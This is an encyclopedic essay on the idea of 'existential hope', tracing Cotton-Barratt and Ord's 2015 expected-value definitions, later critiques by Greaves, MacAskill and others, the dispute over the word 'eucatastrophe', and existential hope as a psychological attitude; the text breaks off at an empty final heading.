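# Existential hope: the concept and its uses since 2015

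## The 2015 report and its definitions

Existential hope is the chance of an event that would make the long-term future far better in expectation. It is the counterpart of "existential risk", the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin that future, such as an asteroid strike that wipes out intelligent life. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term "existential hope" at the start of 2015. Later writers have often used it more loosely to mean a hopeful attitude towards humanity's future. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation, runs a programme under that name.

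The phrase "existential hope" comes from a four-page technical report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015). Cotton-Barratt and Ord were mainly trying to define existential catastrophe, and they came across the idea of hope in the process. Extinction clearly counts as a catastrophe of this kind, but events that leave people alive and wreck their prospects, perhaps permanently, are harder to classify.

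Their answer rests on expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If the future has an even chance of being worth 100 or 20, its expected value is 60. An event can change this figure long before anyone knows how things will turn out. If it raises the chance of the better future to 90%, the expected value immediately rises to 92.

### From extinction to expected value

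The simplest definition Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider equates existential catastrophe with extinction, so an event qualifies if it brings about "the end of existence of our descendants". This definition is clear and easy to understand, but their Example A shows what it misses. A totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano prevents farming for decades and everyone dies. The simple definition counts the eruption as the catastrophe, but most of the damage was done when the regime took control, because extinction was then only a matter of time.

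Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it is adequate because, unlike "existential risk", it is not jargon. They add that all the definitions agree most of the time.

The second definition comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk. In 2013 he defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This definition correctly places the catastrophe in Example A at the regime's arrival. Example B, in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping, is harder to classify. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to avoid it as to avoid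 the others. But if humanity does escape, it becomes very odd to call it one, since the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that the difficulty arises because potential comes in degrees.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves examines what "potential" means. It could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity, so on this reading potential would never fall. It could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. But this reading excludes cases that should count, such as a lasting global dictatorship, which is worrying precisely because it is a future in which humanity does not act well. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly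 understood, is expected value.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had done the same in their third definition, the one they recommend. There they define an existential catastrophe as an event that leads to "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

Suppose that in Example B a free future is worth 100, a permanent regime is worth 0, and a free future is certain before the takeover. The regime then takes over, with a 10% chance of escape, and expected value drops from 100 to 10. This is a catastrophe whatever happens afterwards, so nobody has to decide at the time whether the loss is permanent. If the last chance of escape later closes, expected value drops from 10 to 0. This second loss is small compared with the original 100, but it is everything that was left, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count it as a second existential catastrophe. The fraction lost is therefore measured against the expected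 value remaining at the time. If humanity escapes instead, expected value returns to 100.

The same reasoning applies to near misses. Cotton-Barratt announced the report on the forum LessWrong, in a post of the same name, and a reader asked for past examples. Someone suggested the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which on one contested account left about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans alive. Another reader doubted that Toba fitted, given how well things have gone since. The reply was that, while the outcome was still uncertain, a high probability of extinction reduced expected value by the same proportion. So if the account is right, Toba was a catastrophe from which humanity recovered.

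The definition seems to have changed from the loss of "most expected value" to the loss of "a large fraction" of it. Readers on LessWrong quoted the earlier wording, and so did Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an early 2015 blog post, *Existential risk and hope*. The current text has "a large fraction", as does Greaves's quotation from 2023. Cotton-Barratt and Ord evidently revised the definition but not the comment on Example B, in which humanity still "lost most of the expected value" at the takeover and then most of what remained. The new wording is slightly broader, because a loss of 40% could count as a large fraction but not as most.

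Greaves makes the threshold explicit. Write E for expected value before the event, E(C) for expected value given the event, and E(X) for expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is the large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would be reasonable too. If extinction is also worth 0, the takeover in Example B is well past the line at 50% and exactly on it at 90%. Using extinction as the benchmark does some quiet work here, because a "fraction" of value means nothing until one has said where zero is.

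The 2015 definition omits the word "permanent", which was in Bostrom's. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and die without descendants, after which life returns to normal. If there are enough of these people, the loss of expected value is as great as that from extinction, so the 2015 definition includes the case. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and would put permanence back in to keep attention on harms that last through the whole future.

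### Eucatastrophe and hope

The escape in Example B is an event of the opposite kind. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call it an existential eucatastrophe, which they define as an event that results in "much more expected value after the event than before". An existential hope is the chance of such an event, just as an existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. In the example, people living under the regime have an existential hope of 10%.

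Their past examples are on a much larger scale. They think the origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, because the expected value of the planet's future may have become much bigger when life first arose. The rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may also have been eucatastrophes, to the extent that they were not bound to happen. If intelligence was certain to follow once cells existed, the expected value of the future already included it and did not increase when intelligence arose.

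More generally, they count success in passing any "great filter" as a eucatastrophe. The term comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) reasoned that humanity seems to have a fair chance of spreading lasting life through the universe, yet the space around us looks dead, so any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of ever giving rise to such life. Between dead matter and lasting life there must be a filter, one or more steps that almost nothing gets through, and Hanson worried about how much of it still lies ahead of us. Passing such a step raises expected value. If a future beyond the step is worth 100, failure is worth 0 and the chance of getting through is one in a thousand, expected value is 0.1 before the step and 100 after it.

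### Bad news, disputed values and infinities

Expected value can fall because the world has changed, or only because somebody has learned something. A reader in the LessWrong discussion illustrated the problem with a comet. If people think a strike very unlikely and then learn that a comet is on its way, their estimate of the future's value collapses that day, so the discovery itself would seem to be the existential catastrophe. Another commenter drew the absurd conclusion that people should keep expected value high by never looking into existential risks.

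Cotton-Barratt replied that he and Ord had specified objective probabilities to avoid this. The comet was on its course all along, so seeing it did not change the objective probability of a strike. When pressed to say what an objective probability is, he said that there is a large literature on the question and that they had not wanted to tie the definition to one answer. His own rough idea was an average over the subjective probabilities of many hypothetical observers. A reader objected that averaging guesses does not make them objective. Cotton-Barratt then suggested dropping the word "objective" and imagining an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

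This reply is workable, but it depends heavily on how much the observer knows. An observer who knows too little is surprised by the comet like everyone else. If the laws of the world fix the future, an observer who knows everything gives the actual future a probability of 1 from the start, and no event ever changes that probability. Greaves raises this second problem for chances at the level of fundamental physics. She thinks a better candidate is the kind of chance used in ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world, where a fair coin has a one-half chance of heads and President Kennedy could put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But chemistry, psychology and social science are all large-scale descriptions compared with physics, and it is not obvious which of them should set the chances.

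Greaves leans towards a different remedy, which starts from evidential probabilities, the probabilities that a given body of evidence supports. In her test case, "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and people organise a resistance, reasonably hoping to overthrow it within their lifetimes. Only the regime's inner core knows that powerful AI technology has made its rule permanent. If the public then found out, Greaves's intuition is that they would be learning of a catastrophe that had happened at the takeover.

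Whether the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe under the definition depends on how one calculates expected value "given" the discovery. The usual method is conditioning, which is what people do when they learn something. They discard every possibility in which the discovery does not happen and scale up the rest. Suppose the public gives a 10% chance that the regime is permanent and a 90% chance that it will soon fall and be followed by a free future worth 100. Expected value is then 90. In nearly all the possibilities where people find strong evidence of permanence, the regime really is permanent. Conditioning on the discovery therefore lowers expected value to close to 0, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

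Counterfactual imaging discards no probability. One asks what would be true if the discovery happened, holding fixed whatever the discovery does not cause. Finding evidence does not make a regime permanent, so the 90% probability assigned to a regime that can fall stays there, but in possibilities where people have found misleading evidence that it can't. Expected value is still 90, and the discovery is not a catastrophe. Imaging on the regime becoming permanent instead gives an expected value of 0, as it should. The same distinction between evidence and cause also matters in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle of decision theory in which a choice is a sign of a good result but does not cause it.

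The remedy has trouble with catastrophes that are already known. If a permanent regime took over in 2010 and everyone has known it since, then by 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover. Imaging on it doesn't change the probabilities, so the takeover would seem not to be a catastrophe. Greaves answers that one should use the probabilities from before it happened. She adds that Bayesian accounts of scientific evidence face a parallel problem with facts already known, and that any solution to that problem should work here too. That seems fair, and Greaves's version at least gives a procedure, where the original report relied on the word "objective".

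A second complaint on LessWrong was about the word "value", which one reader called opaque and slippery. The reader suggested that, for Christians, irrefutable proof that their religion was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe. Unlike extinction, expected value depends on who is judging. The example is weak, because the proof would change what Christians believe about the future and not the future itself, but the complaint doesn't depend on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* objects to Bostrom's definition because it groups extinction with futures full of suffering, when many value systems would not rank extinction as the worst outcome. Someone who expects the future to hold more misery than happiness might even consider extinction an improvement.

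Cotton-Barratt accepted the point but denied that it was a fault. He wrote that value is "deliberately subjective" in the definition and stands for whatever we care about, much as "desirable" does in Bostrom's. In his view, what counts as a catastrophe should depend on one's moral framework, and the definition does not require any particular one. He conceded that avoiding this issue is an advantage of the extinction definition. His reply is correct but incomplete, because people who disagree about value may then disagree about which events are catastrophes and which are eucatastrophes, and the definition does not help them settle it. Greaves's formula has a similar problem, since it takes extinction as its benchmark of badness. She acknowledges that those who do not think premature extinction enormously bad would need another benchmark.

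Sandberg worried that expected value may be infinite or undefined, in which case "a large fraction" of it means nothing. This can happen if value has no upper limit and the chances of ever larger outcomes shrink too slowly for the average to settle down. He suggested comparing the whole spread of outcomes by stochastic dominance. One prospect dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. He illustrated this with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with tails so heavy that it has no average. The prospect is plainly worse if its upper half is cut off, and dominance shows this even though there is still no finite average to compare.

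Under this suggestion, dominance can establish that an event made things worse, but not that it destroyed a large fraction of anything. Neither of two prospects dominates if one offers better odds of a decent future and the other better odds of a superb one. Dominance also doesn't help with the case in Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011), where the universe already contains infinite amounts of good and bad and no finite act can change the totals. Sandberg later challenged the premise of infinite value instead. In *What is the upper limit of value?* (2021), Sandberg and Manheim argue that the speed of light and the physics of information put a finite limit on the value our decisions can create, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. Expected value would then be finite too. A sceptic can still assign a tiny probability to physics being wrong in the required way, and even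 that chance of infinite value is enough to bring the problem back.

### The dispute over the name

J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" in his essay "On Fairy-Stories", which he gave as a lecture in 1939 and published in expanded form in 1947. According to Tolkien Gateway's *Eucatastrophe*, he could not find an existing word for the opposite of tragedy. He joined the Greek prefix *eu-*, meaning "good", to "catastrophe", which in the classical sense is a sudden turn. The Tolkien scholar Verlyn Flieger, in *On Fairy Stories*, explains that the turn has its full effect only if disaster was likely and believable beforehand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord dropped that requirement. Their definition therefore includes the origin of life, which did not avert a disaster, as well as events that also fit Tolkien's sense, such as escape from a world regime.

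Early drafts of the report used only the term "existential eucatastrophe", not "existential hope". Then somebody pointed out that "eucatastrophe" is very obscure, and that most people would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad. Cotton-Barratt explained that English has no word for the chance of a good thing, but that "hope" at least gave something of the right impression.

On 10 January 2015, Cotton-Barratt (2015) posted *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?* to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can. He asked which existential hopes people could aim for. The next day, a reader raised the first objection to the name, warning that "existential hope" sounds like the opposite of existential despair. The reader thought it would add to the confusion already caused by "existential risk", which sounds like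 a term from existentialist philosophy. Cotton-Barratt admitted that he hadn't spotted this but did not think it was reason enough to drop the term. The warning was a good one, since many people now use the phrase for a state of mind.

Readers suggested many replacements in the same forum thread. One proposed starting over with "astronomical risks" and "astronomical benefits". Cotton-Barratt was unimpressed by "existential reward" and preferred "existential dream", but a dream does not sound like something one can increase or decrease, as one can a risk. Others suggested "opportunity" and "potentiality", and one person noted that "profit" and "gain" sound mercantile.

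Around the start of 2022, the Foresight Institute offered a bounty of 0.15 ETH (about $500 in cryptocurrency at the time) for a better term than "eucatastrophe". Foresight explained in its announcement that many people who hear the word think someone is pronouncing "catastrophe" oddly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agreed that there was probably room for improvement, according to the forum thread *Was the winner 'efflorescence' or 'peripeteia'?*. Suggestions in the thread included "windfall", "bonanza", "boon" and "anastrophe", meaning an upturn rather than a downturn. Against "anastrophe", one participant reported a view from Foresight's discussions that any word ending in "-strophe" makes people think of disaster. According to a one-word reply in the thread, the winner was "efflorescence", a flowering. Greaves still used "existential eucatastrophe" in 2023.

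## Whether seeking existential hope differs from reducing existential risk

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded from their definitions that people should seek existential eucatastrophes, just as they should try to avoid existential catastrophes. This advice is useful only if eucatastrophes are still possible, people can make them more likely, and seeking them leads to different work from averting threats.

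The easiest claim to grant is that existential eucatastrophes are possible. Life and intelligence have already arisen, and Greaves suggests space settlement, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as future candidates. It is less clear that anyone can make such events more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not argue that anyone can, and only observe that some people are already trying. Greaves leaves the question open because the answer depends on which eucatastrophes are plausible and what resources it would take to raise their chances.

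Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe two strategies. One is to identify and avert specific threats to the future, which reduces existential risk. The other is to steer towards a world that is "robustly well-prepared" for whatever obstacles come, which in their view increases existential hope. When he announced the report on LessWrong, Cotton-Barratt said he saw the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, as reducing risk, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge as increasing hope. But he added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would also be increasing hope if it was aiming to build a safe AI.

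Greaves finds the link between robust preparation and eucatastrophe obscure. Preparation can serve either existential hope or the reduction of existential risk, and if the obstacles ahead are dangers, it is an indirect way of reducing that risk. For example, food stores that could feed humanity through ten years without harvests are a form of preparation, but they protect against extinction. The objection seems right, and it leaves the 2015 report without a clear example of work aimed at existential hope.

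Cotton-Barratt and Ord also concede that their lesson is in some ways not new. Bostrom's definition compares the future with the best that humanity could reach, so it already counts failing to achieve a eucatastrophe as a catastrophe. They keep the concepts of catastrophe and eucatastrophe separate because people think more naturally about events than about non-events. If life fails to arise on a planet where it might have, "a missed eucatastrophe" is a clearer description than "a catastrophe that lasted billions of years while nothing happened".

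Greaves makes the same point about space. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would naturally count as an event, but never founding one would not. Something that made settlement much less likely could still be an event, and therefore a catastrophe. This is a good reason to have two words, but it doesn't show that seeking existential hope is different work from reducing existential risk.

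### When a hope is also a risk

Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that raises expected value by a large amount, at least comparable to the expected value humanity's future already has. In her simple model comparing hope with risk, S is a proposition about the future, such as that humanity will develop wise global institutions. The future is far better if S is true than if it is false, but even if S is false, the future is far better than extinction. Unless S is already almost certainly true or almost certainly false, S coming true would be a eucatastrophe and S turning out false would be a catastrophe. Making S more likely therefore increases existential hope and reduces existential risk at the same time.

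Suppose that the future is worth 100 with S, 10 without it and 0 after extinction. Suppose also that a change counts as a eucatastrophe if it raises current expected value by more than half, and as a catastrophe if it lowers it by more than half.

| Chance of S | Expected value now | If S comes true | If S fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | gain of 45 (82%) | loss of 45 (82%) |
| 95% | 95.5 | gain of 4.5 (5%) | loss of 85.5 (90%) |
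| 5% | 14.5 | gain of 85.5 (590%) | loss of 4.5 (31%) |

If S has an even chance, its coming true is a eucatastrophe and its failure is a catastrophe. At 95%, S is practically the status quo, so its coming true is not a eucatastrophe, but its failure would be a catastrophe. At 5%, only the eucatastrophe label applies. With these values, both labels apply when the chance of S is between about 11% and 63%.

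Weighting each change by its probability removes the difference. At even odds, the gain and the loss both come to 0.5 × 45, or 22.5. At 95%, the likely small gain comes to 0.95 × 4.5 and the unlikely large loss to 0.05 × 85.5, both about 4.3. At 5%, the gain is the large, unlikely change and the loss the small, likely one, so both are again about 4.3. The weighted gain and loss are always equal because current expected value is the weighted average of the two outcomes, and gains and losses measured from an average cancel out.

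So a hope differs from a risk only in which outcome people already expect, not in how much is at stake on each side. The label doesn't affect how much good the work does, because each percentage point added to the chance of S is worth 0.9, whether the chance rises from 5% to 6% or from 95% to 96%. Two people who disagree about how likely S is could do the same work, and one would call it increasing hope while the other called it reducing risk.

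### How high the bar is

The 2015 report requires "much more" expected value but gives no figure. Greaves requires an increase comparable to the existing value. She also mentions a stricter version, which she credits to a remark by Ord, that requires an increase many times the existing value.

Requiring an event to multiply expected value by some factor also limits how likely the event can have been. If the event has probability p, and the future without it is worth at least zero, then expected value beforehand is at least p times the value of the future with it. The event can therefore multiply expected value by at most 1/p. An event that doubles expected value can have been at most 50% likely, and one that multiplies it by ten at most 10% likely.

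Early in 2015 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum proposed two hopes to Cotton-Barratt. One was whole-brain emulation, or running a working copy of a person's brain on a computer, which might end death and pain. The other was fully automating the labour needed to give everyone a comfortable life. Cotton-Barratt agreed that these would add massive value in the medium term, but he was unsure about the long term because he expected people to develop them eventually anyway.

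Skoglund and elteerkers (2023), in *Existential Hope and Existential Risk*, took this reply as a sign that he and Ord had a very high bar in mind. But his doubt was about how likely emulation already was, not how good it would be. If emulation is 95% likely to arrive eventually, its arrival can raise expected value by only about 5%, however wonderful it is, so it would fail even a fairly low bar. The better candidate is the arrival of emulation or automation going well when it could easily have gone badly, which is presumably why Greaves's AI example includes the word "friendly".

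The value of achieving space settlement also depends on how likely it already was. A civilisation spread over many star systems might be worth vastly more than one confined to Earth. But if humanity already had a 90% chance of spreading that far, making it certain would raise expected value by at most 11%. If the chance was 10%, making it certain could multiply expected value by ten. The first small settlement would add less in either case, because it would make spreading that far more likely but not certain.

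### Hope and trajectory change

Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, already had a related concept, the trajectory change. The EA Forum's *Trajectory change* defines it as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had suggested picturing the world's trajectory as a set of graphs, with time along the bottom and wealth, technology, happiness or overall value up the side. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change, while the loss of a much-loved species of dolphin would be a very small one.

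Cotton-Barratt thought eucatastrophes were similar to trajectory changes, with the important difference that eucatastrophes are easier to recognise. It is extremely hard to tell when a trajectory change has occurred, because nobody knows what the long-term future will look like. People can have a much better idea of expected value, so they could recognise an escape from a world regime as a eucatastrophe at once, even if humanity later fell under another one.

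Trajectory changes can also be far too small to be eucatastrophes. Ord has since sorted them into types, which Skoglund and elteerkers summarise. An "enhancement" makes every moment of the future better by some proportion. An "advancement" brings all progress forward by some amount of time, such as automation that arrives a century early and changes nothing else. In the example above, if S is already certain, an enhancement of 1% adds 1 to a future worth 100. That is slightly more than the gain from raising the chance of S by a percentage point, but nobody would call it a eucatastrophe, so someone who looked only for eucatastrophes would overlook it. Ord's analysis makes advancements look less promising than enhancements, and harmful if they bring extinction forward too.

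### Uptake among longtermists

In his own book, *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is closer to Bostrom's wording than to the 2015 definition. Hope fits awkwardly with this. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, as Ord suggests in a note that Greaves discusses, then it can fall but presumably never rise, because a future that was impossible cannot become possible. Escape from a regime would then add nothing to humanity's potential. The 2015 definition led easily to the idea of hope because it used expected value, which can rise as well as fall.

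Others used the phrase more loosely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Planning for Existential Hope* (2018), Anders Sandberg contrasted existential hope with existential risk and described an enormous, open-ended future that would be strange and frightening in places but mostly fantastic. Here the hope is for that future as a whole, and no single event has to bring it about.

Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) is closer to the original sense, but concerns outcomes that could be far more valuable than anything available in our own universe. Dai considers the possibility that our universe is a simulation running inside a richer one. A superintelligence descended from us might search for such universes and work out how to escape into them, persuade their inhabitants to let us out, or otherwise influence what happens there. Dai writes that realising "this kind of existential hope"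 takes more philosophical sophistication than using our own universe well, because no experiment would reveal a mistake in the reasoning.

Dai's practical advice is therefore modest. He wants us to improve civilisation's philosophical competence and build AI whose competence in philosophy keeps up with its other abilities. He admits that the argument may resemble Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward seems to justify paying a stranger who is almost certainly lying. He answers that he is only recommending that we get into a position to find out what to do. This is reasonable, but the same advice would also help prevent catastrophic mistakes at home, so this hope too overlaps with risk reduction.

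In October 2023, Skoglund and elteerkers, the latter of whom runs the Foresight Institute's existential hope programme, made the fullest case for hope as a cause to work on. They preferred the broader term "very positive futures", which also covers utopias and positive trajectory changes. They argued that so little work had been done on such futures that even modest research might reveal good opportunities. They also argued that a clearer idea of what to aim for would help people choose between causes, and thought that hopeful visions could attract people who are put off by talk of risk, especially technological optimists.

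They argue that, if two causes reduce existential risk equally, the one that also increases hope should come first. They suggest that this might favour AI safety over nuclear security, because safe AI could do far more good than nuclear technology. The argument is sound if that good is additional to the reduction in risk. But when S is neither very likely nor very unlikely, the same rise in its probability counts as both more hope and less risk, so adding the two would count one benefit twice.

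Skoglund and elteerkers give the opposing arguments at similar length. Work on very positive futures could wait until the more urgent risks are under control. Preventing catastrophe may be the only workable way to shape the distant future, and enthusiasm for the upside could speed up AI development without enough attention to safety. Utopian movements also have a bad record, and some ended in purges. Skoglund and elteerkers remained unsure how to divide resources between the two kinds of work, and Skoglund thought that most people trying to shape the long-term future should still concentrate on existential risk.

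### Whether survival is enough

In 2015, a LessWrong reader raised a more basic doubt about whether eucatastrophes exist. The reader suggested that every civilisation that survives might eventually reach technological maturity and spread through space, so that all surviving futures end up much alike. The reader also feared that, once people could create powerful AI, they would quarrel over their "personal eucatastrophes" instead of cooperating to avoid disaster.

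Cotton-Barratt tended to agree with a reader that our main influence on the future lies in whether it is a long one. But he thought that focusing on risks could draw too much attention to strategies that tackle them directly, when it might be better to aim at a "positive intermediate state". On this view, hope is useful for finding good strategies, even if their benefit is greater safety. The reader's premise still allows for eucatastrophes. If survival has a 20% chance and extinction is worth 0, an event that guarantees survival multiplies expected value by five. But it implies that all eucatastrophes are gains in safety, so hope is a separate goal only if surviving futures differ greatly in value.

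The philosopher William MacAskill argues that seeking existential hope differs from reducing existential risk. *Introducing Better Futures*, which opens Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), separates "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we survive. For illustration, he sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10% of the best feasible future, which gives an overall expected value of 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

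Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would increase expected value by a quarter, as would removing all risk to survival. That is too small an increase for a eucatastrophe at the threshold used earlier. Perfect Flourishing would increase expected value tenfold, which would meet almost any threshold. The essay does not use the term "existential hope". MacAskill sees tractability as the strongest objection, since it is unclear how anyone could make the distant future flourish. He claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. This is much like Cotton-Barratt's positive intermediate state.

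MacAskill and Assadi develop the argument in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Their target is Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, a rule of thumb for altruists that says to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Let P be that probability and K the expected value of the future if there is no catastrophe. An action that moves these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ changes expected value by

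(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀),

if catastrophe is worth 0. The first term is the action's "existential impact" and the second its "trajectory impact". In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future was worth 100, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Maxipok favours the government anyway. Manheim, in *Eucatastrophes & Dynamic Stability*, describes a similar tension between preventing catastrophe and locking in a wasteful status quo.

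This division is more useful than the one between hope and risk, because an action stays in the same category when the good outcome becomes more likely. It also makes the LessWrong reader's doubt precise, as the claim MacAskill and Assadi call "Dichotomy", that almost all futures are either nearly worthless or close to some very high value and nothing we do can produce one in between. They reject this claim. An immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care. Different groups might divide up space and use their shares well or badly, so that the future achieves any fraction of the best. They also think that values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct, partly because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. They therefore want altruists to work on any "grand challenge" that could alter expected value by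 0.1% or more, a threshold hundreds of times lower than the one for a eucatastrophe. Their main text does not use the term "existential hope".

In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, one commenter defended a weaker form of Dichotomy. The commenter suggested that most of the bad arrangements that could become permanent would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, so preventing them would count as reducing existential risk. This is plausible for a global tyranny but less so for an uneven division of space. Another commenter pointed out that rival governments can agree not to end the world far more easily than they can agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. Viatopia partly addresses this worry because it leaves many futures open, but governments would still have to agree on how to choose among them.

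## Existential hope as an attitude

In the 2015 report, "hope" means a chance, whereas in everyday English it means a feeling. People living under the regime of Example B therefore have an existential hope of 10% even if all of them have given up.

Suppose that people living under a regime have a 40% chance of escape, and that a free future is worth 100 and the regime is worth 0. Escape would be a eucatastrophe. It would raise the expected value of the future from 40 to 100, and on this scale an event that raises it by that much can be at most 40% likely. One woman knows the odds and longs to be free, but she makes no plans for life after the regime and turns the resistance away. She despairs although the existential hope is high. Now suppose that the chance of escape is one in ten thousand. A man who knows this hides seeds for the farm he means to plant after the escape. He hopes, although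 there is almost no existential hope in the report's sense.

Neither of them is wrong about the odds. The chance of escape and people's spirits can each rise without the other. An unnoticed fault in the surveillance system makes escape more likely but cheers no one up, while a false report of a victory might cheer up the woman and change nothing else. The attitude can affect the chance, because people who have given up don't organise, but a correct estimate of 40% already accounts for how many have given up.

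The name made people likely to take the term in its second sense, as a forum reader warned in January 2015. Writers on existential risk had done little to prevent this. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, remarks that nobody in the field seemed to have discussed what "existential" means. The Future of Life Institute wanted listeners to come away from *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*, a podcast from the end of 2018, "feeling inspired and motivated". A biography of the philosopher SJ Beard in a 2023 book on global risk mentions their work on "building existential hope in the possibility of" good futures. Here people have hope in the possibility, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used "hope" for the possibility itself.

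The science journalist Richard Fisher used both senses in a 2023 essay taken from *The Long View*, his book on long-term thinking. He explained existential hope as the idea that there could be "radical turns for the better" if people commit themselves to bringing them about. He then asked his readers to cultivate hope "when all feels bleak". Fisher added the condition about commitment. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the origin of life, which nobody set out to bring about, as a probable eucatastrophe.

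### Sandberg on the grounds for hope

Anders Sandberg asked whether people have any grounds for existential hope in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, a blog post from December 2018. He started from Jayne Waterworth's book *A Philosophical Analysis of Hope*, which sets four conditions for hoping. The person must have an idea of an uncertain possibility, desire an objective, want that desire to be satisfied, and take an anticipatory stance towards the objective. The third condition is separate from the second because someone trying to give up smoking may want a cigarette without wanting to satisfy that want, and so isn't hoping for one. The man with the seeds meets all four conditions, while the woman under the regime meets only the first three.

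Waterworth also distinguishes hope "because of reality" from hope "in spite of reality". Sandberg's example of the first is the hope of fixing climate change, since people have some idea of how it might happen. His example of the second is the hope that humanity will one day resurrect the dead, since nobody knows where to begin. The distinction therefore doesn't depend only on the odds. Someone's hope of escape could still be "because of reality" if they know of a way out that works one time in ten thousand.

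Sandberg thinks that existential hope can be of the first kind, although it is also the most extraordinary hope anyone could have. People can affect the future to some extent, and no law of nature seems to make an early catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation inevitable. Humanity has already changed the rules for itself in very positive ways. It has also discovered facts that greatly expanded the size and value of its future, and may discover more.

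The past changes are the best of these reasons because they show that large improvements do happen. The absence of a law against success shows only that success is possible, and the hopes Sandberg puts in the other group are possible too. Learning that the universe is bigger than people thought is the comet problem in reverse, because only their estimate changes. The discovery counts as a eucatastrophe only if it leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done. These limits don't refute Sandberg's claim, because he says only that existential hope is "potentially" of the first kind.

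He also distinguishes hope from optimism, a general disposition to expect good things. A hopeful person can see overwhelming problems and still hope that something will get humanity through, and even a little of this hope may be enough to prevent despair.

The psychologist C. R. Snyder studied hopefulness as a trait with two parts: agency, the sense that one can achieve one's goals, and pathways, the plans one can think of for achieving them. Sandberg reports that the trait predicts students' academic results even after allowing for intelligence, personality and past achievement. Among law students, hope but not optimism predicted achievement, though both contributed to satisfaction with life. Sandberg wished his readers this disposition towards existential hope.

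It is uncertain how far these findings apply to humanity's future. A law student's results depend a good deal on their own work, whereas one person's efforts have hardly any effect on whether civilisation flourishes. The search for eucatastrophes has also mostly lacked pathways, and a hopeful temperament doesn't supply them, though it might keep people looking. Sandberg makes roughly this case when he says that someone who sees more possibilities is more likely to find one worth hoping for.

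"Existential hope" also has a separate use in the philosophy of hope. Pawlett Jackson's *Hope and Necessity* (2019) adopts a distinction between specific hopes, such as the hope that it won't rain tomorrow, and "fundamental hope", a basic disposition towards the future. A person with fundamental hope can accept that a cause is lost without concluding that everything is. Pawlett Jackson finds arguments for a "dispositional existential hope" of this kind in the essayist Rebecca Solnit and the theologian Rowan Williams. Solnit bases it on the world's unpredictability. Many social changes looked very unlikely shortly before they happened, so activists cannot know that their own cause is hopeless. Williams bases it on a sense that reality always exceeds what people can grasp, and Pawlett Jackson finds this argument more satisfying.

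Solnit's argument implies that the probabilities are unknown, which makes it hard to calculate expected value. It is a good argument against being certain that all is lost, but it gives little reason to expect things to go well, because unpredictability leaves as much room for disasters as for breakthroughs.

### Singler's fieldwork

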